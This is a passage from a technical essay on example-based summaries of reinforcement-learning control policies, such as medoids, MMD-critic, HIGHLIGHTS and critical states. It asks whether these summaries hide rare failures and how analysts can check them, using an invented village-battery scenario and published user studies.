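where $K_{C,C}$ is the table of similarities between the criticisms. Its log-determinant is about zero when the criticisms are all far apart and strongly negative when two of them are nearly the same, so this term enforces diversity.

For prototypes at 0 and 10 and a width of 1, the witness function is 0.09 at a surplus of 2 but only 0.01 at 14. The prototypes miss the failures completely, but the witness function measures how much of the data the prototypes misrepresent, and there are only five failures. The largest value, 0.22, is right next to the sunny prototype, because that prototype makes up half of the summary while sunny days make up less than 40% of the record and are spread out around 10. The first criticism is therefore a sunny day almost identical to the one already shown. The next five are mild days near 1.9 and −1.9,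 sunny days near 12.4 and 7.6, and a day near 0. A failure comes seventh, or eighth if the record includes the faulty meter reading, which then comes seventh.

Jitkrittum (2017), presenting the method to a reading group, asked what would happen without the diversity term. Without it, the first 265 or so criticisms in this record would all be sunny days within one unit of the sunny prototype, and about 930 ordinary days would be chosen before the first failure.

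The kernel width matters as well:

| Kernel width | Witness function near 10 | At 2 | At 14 | Place of the first failure among the criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 | around 30th |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 7th |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 3rd |

The widest kernel, with a width of 4, looks best, but it ranks the failure third only because the diversity term favours points at the edge of the record. At this width the failures count as sunny days, which the summary already over-represents, so the witness function is negative at the failures. A faulty reading at 40 would again come first. The width setting is optional in *Xplique's MMDCritic*, a software version of the method, so an analyst can easily run it without considering the width.

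Kim and colleagues' examples also suggest that criticisms are mostly unusual rather than important. The criticisms for photographs of dogs included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. One of the paper's peer reviewers wrote that the second step looked like a method for selecting outliers, and complained that the paper didn't compare it with any existing one (NIPS, 2016), which seems a fair objection. Criticisms are still a clear improvement on prototypes alone for someone willing to look through a dozen of them, and the pilot study with people was encouraging.

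### Weights and guaranteed distances

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight. ProtoDash, from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), learns a weight for each. Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, write the objective that the two methods share as

$$\ell(\mathbf{w}) = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{T}\mathbf{w} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{w}^{T}K\mathbf{w}$$

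where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ holds each candidate's average similarity to the data and $K$ holds the similarities between candidates. ProtoDash adds the candidate that promises the steepest increase, then recalculates all the weights, none of which may be negative.

In the 1,000-day record, with a kernel width of 1, the days near 0 and 10 get weights of 0.42 and 0.28, close to the true ratio of mild to sunny days. This removes the redundant second example near 10. But each large group still gets three examples before the failures get one. When a failure is chosen, its weight will be tiny, so the reader can at least see that such days are rare.

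Gurumoorthy and colleagues also show that k-medoids is a special case of their own method, which maximises

$$f(P) = \sum_{j} q_j \max_{i \in P} S_{ij}$$

Here $P$ is the set of examples, $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between example $i$ and day $j$, and $q_j$ is the weight of day $j$. Without special knowledge, every day gets the same weight, but an analyst who knows which days were failures can give those days more. If each failure day counts as ten ordinary days, the third medoid goes to the failures, because placing it there reduces the weighted distance slightly more than using it to split the mild days.

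In set-cover selection, the analyst chooses a radius $r$, and the program looks for the smallest set of examples such that every recorded day lies within $r$ of one of them. This limits how badly the summary can represent any recorded day. With a radius of 3.5, two examples are enough, and a sunny day at 10.5 covers the failures. The summary is guaranteed to include a failure only if the radius is smaller than the gap of about 1 between 14 and the sunniest success. With a radius of 0.9, the summary grows to about nine examples, as many as k-means needed.

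### Days on which the decision matters

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in their survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, that most methods choose prototypes without using the model they are meant to explain. For a policy, the obvious basis for choosing prototypes is the consequences of its actions.

HIGHLIGHTS does this with action values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the policy expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

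$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS selects the most important states from simulations of the policy, meaning those where the choice of action matters most, and shows a short clip around each. In the paper's example, a turn in a city matters little if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. When the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one if it is more important. In a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the new state is instead compared with the most similar state in the summary, which keeps the selected situations varied.

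Amir and Amir tested both methods on people who had to choose the better of two agents playing Mrs. Pacman. Each summary had five clips of 40 steps, taken from 50 simulated games. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips in the first experiment (40 people), and about 3 times as high in the second (48 people). The diverse variant beat the basic one only on the hardest pair of agents. For that pair, participants often mentioned a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent, so this way of choosing clips can reveal a failure.

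The method remains a standard reference, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study. However, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the largest gaps tend to show an agent at its best, and proposes broader criteria that should also reveal its limitations. Another variant in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* measures the gap between the best and second-best actions.

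To apply these rules to the village, suppose that a broken voltage limit costs 10 points, that throttling the solar plants avoids it at a cost of 1, and that everything else is free:

| Day | Charge batteries | Throttle solar plants | Do nothing | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sunny | 0 | −1 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Failure, true values | −10 | −1 | −10 | 9 | 9 |
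| Failure, policy's estimates | 0 | −1 | −10 | 10 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS and the second-best rule both use the policy's own value estimates, which are as high for charging the batteries on the failure day as on other sunny days. Both rules therefore score the failures like any other sunny day. If HIGHLIGHTS picks five of these 400 days at random, the chance of including a failure is 6%. The diverse variant doesn't help, because a failure can't displace a sunny day that is equally important. With the true values, the second-best rule would rank the failure day far ahead of an ordinary sunny day, but HIGHLIGHTS would rank it just below one.

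The same problem can arise with any policy that always takes the action it values most. If it fails on a day when another action would have succeeded, its values for that day must be wrong, so its own estimates are a poor guide to its avoidable failures. Amir and Amir similarly warn that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important, and they suggest combining several agents' estimates. They also note that the gap may mean little when there are many possible actions, since an agent would never consider the worst one. That is a problem for the Slovenian policy, whose seven commands can each take any value between −1 and 1.

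In *xSRL* (2025), Shefin, Rahman and colleagues train one network to estimate a finished policy's future reward and another to estimate its future safety violations. They add both estimates to a graph from their earlier method, CAPS, which clusters the policy's states and draws arrows for the actions that lead from one cluster to another. They calculate the risk of taking an action in a cluster by averaging the estimated risk over all the states in that cluster.

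For the sunny cluster of 400 days, a perfect risk estimate would be 5 in 400, or 1.25%. Seeing that number next to the sunny medoid helps readers learn that something occasionally goes wrong, but not on which days. The researchers also flag individual states whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and these would be a better source of examples.

The risk estimates are rough. In a simulated navigation task, the normalised root-mean-square error between the graph's risk values and those for the agent's actual behaviour ranged from 33% to 63% across five test settings. The paper's introduction gives the error as below 33.5%, but that is true in only one of the five settings. The added risk information didn't help people much either. In a study with 270 participants, those who saw an unsafe agent answered 60.37% of the questions correctly with both xSRL and the plain CAPS graph. For safe agents,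 the figures were 77.4% with xSRL and 73.7% with CAPS. A risk network learns from recorded violations, so it will probably be least reliable where violations are rarest.

### Separating failures from successes

When the record already shows which days broke a limit, the analyst doesn't need an estimate. The simplest rule is to divide the record into successes and failures and cluster each separately. In the 1,000-day record, this gives medoids at 0 and 10 for the successes and one at 14 for the failures. The five failures are also few enough to show in full. If there were more, clustering them would help to distinguish different causes.

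A reader who judges each day by its nearest example now predicts all five failures. However, about nine successful days have a surplus above 12, which is closer to 14 than to 10, so the reader wrongly predicts that those days fail too. Correct predictions fall from 995 to 991, so the new summary has slightly lower average fidelity, but most operators would gladly accept nine false alarms to get five warnings.

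*Reducing climate risk in energy system planning* (Hilbers, Brayshaw and Gandy, 2022) uses a version of this idea that avoids the false alarms here. It ranks all days by how much strain they put on the system, labels a fixed share at the top "extreme" and the rest "regular", and takes half of the examples from each group. For the village, an analyst could rank days by how little room was left in the batteries. If the top 1% count as extreme, the extreme group contains the five failures and the five sunniest successes. Two examples from each group give days at 0, 10, 12.5 and 14.

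| Rule | Surplus on the four days shown | Successes predicted | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | −0.8, 0.8, 9.3, 11.0 | 995 of 995 | 0 of 5 |
| Farthest-first | 0, 7, 10.5, 14 | about 990 of 995 | 5 of 5 |
| MMD-critic, width 1 | 0, 1.9 and two days near 10 | 995 of 995 | 0 of 5 |
| Half from extreme days | 0, 10, 12.5, 14 | 995 of 995 | 5 of 5 |

The example at 12.5 shows how far the policy can be pushed before it fails. A ranking also works when the record contains only near misses. But it doesn't protect against bad data. A faulty voltage meter can put a harmless day at the top of the list, so somebody has to check for that.

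The examples no longer reflect how often each kind of day occurs, so the summary should state those frequencies, such as that 14 stands for five days in 1,000. Amir and Amir likewise recommend telling readers how likely each state is, so that they don't give a single event too much or too little weight.

### What extreme days do for energy planning

Energy planners have experience with such mixed summaries because they can check how a bad choice of days affects the system they plan. They use a model to calculate how many power plants, lines and storage units to build for a few representative days. They can then simulate the resulting system over the whole record and measure the unserved energy, the demand that it fails to meet.

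Many planners add extreme days to the clustered ones. *Representative Days and Hours with Piecewise Linear Transitions for Power System Planning* (2023) keeps every day on which an area reaches its highest net load (demand minus available wind power). *Capturing Chronology and Extreme Values of Representative Days* (2023) reports that using 14 days chosen to preserve extreme values (under 4% of the year) gave a total cost within 2% of the full-year result and cut computing time by up to 99%. This result doesn't show how much the extreme values contributed, since 14 ordinary medoids might have done nearly as well on cost.

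Hilbers and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the days, in a model with six regions, wind power and storage. Two used ordinary clustering, one representing each cluster by its average and the other by its medoid. A third added the days with the highest demand and the lowest wind in each region. For the other three, they ran a first version of the system through the whole record and looked for days with unserved energy or high generating costs. They conclude that choosing days by how the system performs can work better than choosing them from demand and weather alone, mainly because it finds and keeps the relevant extreme events.

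They also warn that the day with the highest demand may be the wrong one to add, because high demand may not be a problem if there is plenty of wind or stored energy. The same is true of the village with 12-unit batteries. A surplus of 13 is harmless if the batteries start the day empty, but a surplus of 10 breaks the limit if they already hold 8 units. An analyst who added the sunniest day to the summary could easily include a day when the policy succeeds and miss the day when it fails.

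Running the system first takes extra time. With 30 representative days, a typical calculation took 22 minutes instead of 3, though the full three-year record took about 1,000 minutes. *Extreme events in time series aggregation* also chooses its extreme days by testing the planned system, checking either whether it can meet demand or how large the shortfall is.

A policy summary could use the same loop. The analyst predicts the outcome of every recorded day from its nearest example, compares the predictions with the record, and adds one of the days that were predicted incorrectly. If the summary starts with medoids at 0 and 10, the first round adds a failure at 14. The second adds one of the nine successes above 12, such as the day at 12.3, and the four examples then predict all 1,000 days correctly.

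## Do readers notice what a summary leaves out?

An analyst with the whole record can find the days that a summary gets wrong and add them. Readers who see only the summary can't check it against the record, so to notice a missing failure they have to think of a situation the summary doesn't show and ask how the policy would handle it.

None of the user studies discussed here tests whether people notice when a medoid summary omits a rare failure. The closest is *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), which left an important situation out of a summary of a policy that plays the video game Pong and found no measurable drop in people's trust in the policy.

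### What a missing critical state can reveal

Huang and colleagues summarise a policy by its critical states, those where the choice of action matters a great deal. HIGHLIGHTS also selects states of this kind.

They give two definitions. By the first, a state is critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) < t$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy's choice is, and $t$ is a threshold set by the analyst. By the second, a state is critical if the best action is much better than a random one:

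$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

$Q(s,a)$ is again the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The researchers found the second definition more reliable. They had trained their policies to act as randomly as possible in states where the choice of action matters little, and such a policy may look random by relying on quirks of its environment.

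The second definition uses the average action where HIGHLIGHTS uses the worst one. With the village's invented costs from earlier, a failure day scores 6 and an ordinary sunny day 3.7 when the true action values are used, so the failure would rank first. When the policy's own estimates are used, the two days tie again, at 3.7.

Readers of critical states can sometimes learn from what is missing. Suppose a car's critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crossing, but no pedestrian stepping into the road elsewhere. A passenger can infer that the policy may not treat this situation as critical, and be ready to take over. Medoids don't support this inference, since a situation may be missing only because it is uncommon.

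### A wrong action and a missing one

For the Pong study, Huang and colleagues recruited 72 people online and divided them into six groups. One group saw a correct set of critical states. Four groups each saw a set with one fault: a missing critical state, a wrong action, or an unimportant state presented as critical (in a mild and a clear version). The last group was told only that the policy wins 95% of its games.

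The participants first judged whether the choice of action was critical in each of six situations from the game. They then saw their summary, rated the policy, and said whether they would take control from it in the same six situations. The summary with a missing state never showed the policy having to move its paddle up quickly to reach a ball coming from above, which one of the six situations required.

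People who saw a set with a wrong action trusted the policy much less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Leaving out a critical state did not significantly worsen any of these ratings. People whose set lacked a critical state or included an unimportant one tended to take control more often in the two critical situations, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

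With about 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average ratings of two such groups would have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So the result doesn't show that people ignore omissions altogether.

However, the researchers had asked participants about the missing kind of situation minutes before showing them the summary. Most readers get no such prompt, and an engineer looking at two medoids of a voltage controller may never think of a sunny day on which the batteries start half full. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Readers of a medoid summary could easily do the same if every example shows a success.

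Taking control is also an imperfect sign that someone has noticed a gap. Almost half the people who saw the correct set wanted to take over in a critical situation, even though they had just seen the policy handle a similar one.

### Telling a better policy from a worse one

The second study used a method much closer to SBX and two trained policies that steered a car past slower traffic in a simulator. On average, Policy A crashed once every 700 steps. Policy B, which had trained for less than a third as long, crashed once every 640 steps and failed in a few simple situations that A could handle.

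For each policy, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. They used k-means to group these into ten clusters by their latent vectors, and showed the most critical state in each cluster. SBX also applies k-means to latent vectors, but it clusters the whole record and shows the centres. Filtering first gives rare conditions a much better chance of appearing in the summary. If a situation makes up 1% of the record and all its states rank among the 1,000 most critical, it makes up 10% of the states clustered.

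Sixty people, in three groups, saw either these critical states, a one-minute recording or randomly chosen states. Everyone judged both policies, A and B. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more willing to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). That group's trust ratings also favoured A, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The study had no medoid group. The random states are the nearest substitute because they also show mostly common situations. People who saw them rated the two policies about equally. Medoids may well have the same weakness, although a full day's trajectory contains more information than a single state.

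Critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy than the other two kinds of summary did. This extra trust helps in situations the policy can handle, but people extended it to the worse policy too.

### Applying an example to a new situation

A reader who sees the right examples still has to work out what they imply for other days. Lage and colleagues tested this with 147 people, each of whom saw a set of examples and predicted nine further actions. They designed one type of summary for each of the two kinds of reader they had modelled, who go by similarity or by the policy's goal. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

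| Task | Summary designed for similarity | Summary designed for goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing HIV treatments | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Moving around a grid of coloured squares | 38% | 37% | 20% |

When asked how they made their predictions in the HIV task, 78% of participants described comparing each case with the examples, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary designed for similarity matched this reasoning and helped them predict. In the grid task, 15% described using similarity and 27% described inferring a goal, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Participants who inferred a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who used similarity. Which summary they had seen made no difference for those who inferred a goal.

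A summary can fail because its designer misjudged how people would use it. Lage and colleagues suspect that people rely more on similarity when a task is unfamiliar. Even in the best case, participants got fewer than half of the HIV predictions right, while a simulated reader using the matching method got 67% on the same questions.

Readers may also compare the wrong features. Some participants thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigates only by colour. Similarly, if a village summary includes a failure with a surplus of 14 that happened on a hot Sunday in June, a reader might conclude that the policy fails in hot weather or at weekends, and not expect trouble on a cool April day when the batteries start half full. Adding a failure to a summary may not help much unless a label explains the cause.

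*CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that labels help. Each node in a CAPS graph is a cluster of states with a description such as "high up on the left slope". The researchers showed each of 120 online participants one moment from Mountain Car and asked which node matched it. They then revealed the answer and asked what the car would do next.

With the CAPS graph, 70% of responses were right on both questions, compared with 16% for the better of two older types of graph. The abstract's figures of 80% and 10% cover only the 20 slowest responses for each graph. The older graphs had no written descriptions, so the descriptions in the CAPS graph may explain much of the gain.

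The test didn't include anything that was missing from the graph. All three moments came from distinct, ordinary stages of an episode. CAPS would tend to leave out rare conditions, because a node's label includes a description only if it applies to more than a set share of the node's states. The graph uses at most 500 recorded steps, which would be about five days for a voltage controller.

### Preferring a summary and learning from it

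Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) argue in *SySLLM* that people can watch only a few demonstrations and that their understanding of a policy depends heavily on which ones they see. Their method, also called SySLLM, gives a language model a written log of many episodes and asks it to describe the policy.

The 2026 version, *From Actions to Words*, compares these descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS videos. The 192 participants judged agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent succeeded in 93% of episodes, a short-sighted one in 77%, and one that acted at random in none. After watching two minutes of an agent's behaviour, 75.5% of participants said the text reflected its policy better than the video highlights.

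In a second task, people saw either a text summary or a highlights video and had to pick out the agent it described from three short clips. They gave about the same number of correct answers with either format, with no significant difference for any agent, but readers of the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent. An operator's preference for one kind of summary is therefore poor evidence that it helps them predict the policy better, and the same caution applies to the Slovenian operators' approval of the three medoids.

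The written summaries can leave out failures too. The published excerpts for the agent with a 93% success rate describe how efficiently it reaches the key and the door, but don't mention the 7% of episodes in which it failed. Another agent, which had to open a red door before a blue one, failed in 12% of episodes, but its excerpts describe only success. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries, and newer models might do better.

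The researchers checked for omissions by having graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points. But the students had no reason to mention a failure that didn't appear in the video, so its absence from the SySLLM summary would not lower the score.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) found the opposite pattern, with better answers but little difference in ratings. They gave 20 people two kinds of summary of teams of agents. One showed a separate graph for each agent and highlighted its most likely sequence of tasks. The other showed the team's three most frequent plans and how often each occurred. People answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the team plans and 3.1 with the separate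 graphs. They rated the team plans as more complete, but not significantly better on the other six measures, which included understanding and trust.

Boggess and colleagues suggest that the separate graphs may mislead because the agents' most likely sequences don't necessarily occur together. They did not test this explanation on its own, and the separate graphs were also harder to compare. An invented village with two houses shows how the problem could arise:

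| Share of days | House 1 charges its battery | House 2 charges its battery |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | late | early |
| 30% | early | late |
| 30% | early | not at all |

House 1 charges early on 60% of days. House 2 charges early on 40% of days, more often than it does anything else. A summary that showed each house's most common behaviour would show both charging early, but they never do so on the same day. A medoid that covers the whole network avoids this problem because it is a real day.

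Showing the most frequent plans can also leave out most of the episodes. In the largest search-and-rescue simulation, 100 episodes produced 100 different plans, so any three would cover only 3% of the episodes.

### When the worst case gets too much attention

The obvious remedy for omissions is to show unusual cases alongside typical ones. Kim and colleagues concluded from a pilot study that the typical examples (prototypes) and unusual ones (criticisms) chosen by MMD-critic help people understand and reason about data. The result is preliminary and concerns data sets, and noticing how a controller fails may be harder.

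Extreme examples can also distort a reader's judgement, though the evidence, from *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026), concerns a language model rather than people. The paper's method, R2PO, uses a small open model to improve simple controllers. The model proposes a controller's settings, and a simulator runs the controller for 20 episodes. The model is then called again as a critic, to read about the results and revise the settings.

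In one version, the critic saw the best, worst and median episodes. On Cart Pole, 304 of its 1,000 revisions lowered the reward. In 233 of those, the critic's reasoning cited the worst episode even though the median one had gone better. In a Pong example, the three episodes scored 2, 3 and 3, and the average over all 20 was 2.95. The critic based its revision on the episode that scored 2, and the average fell to 0.15. Abu Hara and colleagues call this focus on the worst episode salience bias.

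They compared three ways of presenting the results. These are the figures for Cart Pole:

| What the critic saw | Revisions that lowered the reward | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| One episode with a near-average reward | 29.3% | +16.0 |
| Best, worst and median episodes | 30.4% | +5.6 |
| Median episode and statistics for all 20 | 13.7% | +45.3 |

The statistics included the lowest and highest rewards and the number of failures. The version with the median and statistics earned a higher average reward on eight of ten tasks, while the three-episode version was slightly ahead on the other two. In the version with statistics, the critic was also told to leave a controller nearly unchanged if it was already doing well. The researchers report that the method remains competitive without this rule, so the rule probably doesn't fully explain the higher rewards.

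The table only partly supports the idea that the worst episode caused the damage. Revisions based on a single near-average episode were harmful almost as often as those based on the three episodes, although the single episode gave a larger average gain. The critic may also have cited the worst episode in many revisions that worked. The table shows more clearly that examples without frequencies are a poor basis for changing a controller.

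People may not react as the critic model did, and they often read a summary for a different purpose. The critic's task was to raise the average reward, so giving one bad episode so much weight was a mistake. An operator deciding whether a policy can run unsupervised has good reason to give a voltage violation more weight than its frequency alone would justify.

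## How can a given summary be checked?

There seems to be no accepted standard for checking a medoid summary. *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* lists the lack of a universally accepted measure of explanation quality among its limitations, and uses several partial measures instead. An operator mainly needs to know whether a safe-looking medoid represents days on which the policy fails. The checks below are in roughly the order an analyst would run them.

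### Write down the intended range

The analyst should write down the conditions the summary is meant to cover before looking at the medoids, because afterwards they may be tempted to claim only what the medoids show. For the invented village, these conditions might be midday surpluses from −3 to 15 units, morning battery charge anywhere from empty to full, and the present network. The voltage must stay below 1.05 times its nominal value.

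An analyst can find gaps in the record by counting the days in each part of the range. In the 1,000-day record, nearly all mild days have a surplus below 3 and nearly all sunny days have one above 7, so the record can't support a claim about a half-clouded day with a surplus of 5. The analyst should also count the days for each combination of conditions. Eighteen steps of surplus and four levels of battery charge make 72 combinations, and many of them will probably have no recorded days. These counts can't reveal a condition that nobody thought to list, and they don't measure how the policy performs.

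### Compare each medoid with the worst days in its cluster

The next check takes an afternoon and needs no new data. For each cluster, the analyst compares the medoid's outcome with the worst outcome and counts the failures. With invented voltages, the example gives:

| Cluster | Days | Highest voltage on the medoid day | Highest voltage in the cluster | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
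|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Sunny | 400 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 5 (1.25%) | 2.6% |

The sunny medoid is safe, but 5 of the 400 days it represents are unsafe. Checking the outcomes directly finds every recorded failure, whichever features the analyst used for clustering. If only one of the checks in this section is possible, it should be this one.

The analyst has to count whole days, not overlapping windows. Somebody should also look at the worst few days in each cluster, in case a faulty meter produced them. The check misses failures that never occurred during the recording and harm that the record doesn't measure, such as battery wear.

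### Measure coverage on new days

A summary may represent its own record well and later days badly. To test this, the analyst sets aside $n$ days that played no part in the clustering and calculates the share that lie farther than a radius $r$ from every medoid:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_{m \in M} d(x_i, m) > r\right]$$

Here $M$ is the set of medoids, and the bracket counts 1 for an uncovered day and 0 for any other. If $k$ of the $n$ days are uncovered, the exact 95% upper bound on the true share is the value of $p$ that solves

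$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

For $k = 0$ this is the exact form of the rule of three. If none of 300 days is uncovered, the upper bound on the share of all days that are uncovered is 1%. With one uncovered day the bound rises to 1.6%, and with three to 2.6%. An analyst who has only two years of data and can spare 130 days can't get the bound below 2.3%.

A sample with no uncovered days doesn't rule out rare failures. With a radius of 3.5, about 0.55% of the village's days are uncovered, and the policy fails on nearly all of them. A sample of 300 days would contain none of these days 19% of the time. The analyst would then correctly report that at most 1% of days are uncovered, but the policy could still fail on one day in 200.

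### How large should the radius be?

A large enough radius makes any summary look complete, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing it. Conformal prediction provides one by using past scores to set a cut-off that new cases will exceed at a known rate. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to learned policies.

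For a medoid summary, the score is a day's distance to the nearest medoid. The analyst chooses the share $\alpha$ of ordinary future days that may fall outside the radius, measures the distances for $n$ fresh calibration days, and sorts them from smallest to largest. The radius is the distance in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that the analyst records another 1,000 days, with the same mixture as the first 1,000, and sets $\alpha$ to 1.5%. The position is 986, and the distance there is about 2.6. The rule works because a new day of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the enlarged ranking, and only 15 of those places lie beyond the radius.

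With $r = 2.6$, the check flags all five failure days and about nine ordinary ones. Other choices of $\alpha$ give different results:

| Share allowed outside | Radius | Failures flagged | Ordinary days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 5 of 5 | 44 |
| 1.5% | 2.6 | 5 of 5 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 4.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

In the last row, the analyst asks for so few alarms that the failures themselves set the radius, and none of them lies beyond it. Conformal prediction controls how often familiar days trigger an alarm. Calibration on familiar cases can't determine what share of unfamiliar ones a detector will catch, because that depends on how far they are from the familiar ones. Prashant and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as guaranteeing detection.

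The rule also depends on future days resembling the calibration days. Prashant and colleagues likewise require a large, representative calibration set. If the company calibrates in winter, far more than 1.5% of summer days may fall outside. The village should produce about five alarms a year if the calibration days are representative, so five in one month would suggest that the weather or the network has changed.

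A coverage check gives no warning when the features don't separate a failure from a success. In the earlier battery example, Monday's success was far closer in latent space to Tuesday's failure than to Wednesday's success. If Monday is the medoid, any radius that includes Wednesday also includes Tuesday. Long windows cause a related problem because they add dimensions. In 100 dimensions with equal spread, a radius that leaves out about 1.5% of days would flag only about one in ten failures displaced by 4 standard deviations. It is therefore worth measuring coverage with at least two sets of features, including the quantities engineers expect to cause trouble.

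### Rebuild the summary with other settings

A summary depends on the number of clusters, the random starting positions and the features. The analyst can repeat the clustering with different choices of each, then report which medoids change and whether any medoid shows a failure.

In the village, the summary needs nine scenarios to include the failures. Somebody who tried every number from two to eight would see no failures and might call the summary stable. SBX uses stability across random starts to help choose the number of scenarios. This protects against arbitrary clusters, but a summary can leave out the same failures on every run.

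Changing the features is more revealing. Suppose 4 units of surplus were left over on each failure day and none on the others. If the analyst includes this leftover amount as a second feature alongside the surplus and multiplies it by 3, the failures are about 12.6 units from the sunny average instead of 4. Giving them their own centre then reduces total squared error by about 790, compared with 382 for splitting the mild days, so they get a medoid even with only three clusters. If the analyst reports this result, readers can see that the original summary depended on leaving out the outcome.

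Terra and colleagues show that the cutoffs between levels such as low and high can affect how many states a text summary covers. With cutoffs at the medians, 27.6% of the recorded states in the LunarLander task matched no condition in the summary. With cutoffs chosen by a decision tree, the share was 6.8%, and the rules' accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. But better predictions don't always come with better coverage. Across all their tasks, going from two levels to five raised the average F1 score from 59.1 to 75.1 and also raised the share of unmatched states from 2.1% to 5.0%.

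### Plant a failure and see whether it shows

The checks so far can't establish whether the summary would reveal a failure that nobody knows about. An analyst can test this by creating one:

1. A colleague secretly chooses a rare condition, such as a surplus above 12 with the batteries more than half full.
2. The colleague alters the policy so that it fails there, for example by replacing its charging commands with zero.
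3. The analyst runs the altered policy on the same weather and rebuilds the summary with the same settings.
4. Readers who don't know about the change see either the original summary or the new one, and say on which days they would take control.

Including the original summary matters because some readers will suspect a fault in any policy. Repeating the test with more and less common conditions shows how frequent a failure must be before it shows up in the summary.

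For the village, the analyst clustered the days by surplus alone, which the policy can't influence, so both medoids would stay the same however often the altered policy failed. The reader would see a failure only if one of the two medoid days happened to meet the chosen condition.

In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) come closest to running this test on a policy summary. They built a driving agent that used a well-trained policy in three lanes of a motorway and, in the leftmost lane, a crude policy that only accelerated or only braked. They scored candidate summaries of five episodes each. For each candidate, they trained a program to imitate the agent from those five episodes, and the score was the average log-probability that the program gave to the agent's real actions in other episodes.

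Each of 160 participants saw a summary with a high or a low score, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Those who saw the high-scoring summary were better at picking the scenes where the agent was about to act badly (p = 0.02). This is encouraging, and a medoid summary can be scored without recruiting anyone. But a fault that affects one lane in four is probably much more common than the village's failures, and a score averaged over ordinary episodes gives rare ones little weight. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues also found that people who saw a collision in a summary tended to match the summary to any agent that collided, regardless of speed or lane changes.

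### What planted defects have revealed about other explanations

Researchers have planted defects in image classifiers for longer, with sobering results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It was 97% accurate on backgrounds alone. Heat maps of the parts of each picture that mattered to the classifier did highlight the background, so the explanations contained evidence of the defect.

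People made limited use of such evidence. In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers. Many noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the defective model. The participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mostly because they could see its wrong predictions. If every example in a medoid summary is a success, readers have no visible errors to judge by.

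In a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a defect they don't know to look for. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and warned only some of their 200 participants about possible false clues. On a scale from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5, the median rating of a defective model was 4 without an explanation. Among participants who weren't warned, the median was 3 with each of the three types of explanation. Only participants who were warned and saw which named concepts the model used rejected it, with a median of 2. With lists of influential training examples, the type of explanation closest to a medoid summary, the median was 3 with or without the warning.

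Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations of defective and sound models on pictures without the false clue. If the explanations look alike, a person who sees only those pictures has no reason to suspect the defective model. In their tests, rankings of concepts and of training examples did not differ significantly between the two models. An analyst can compare the medoids of the original and altered policies in the same way before asking readers to study them.

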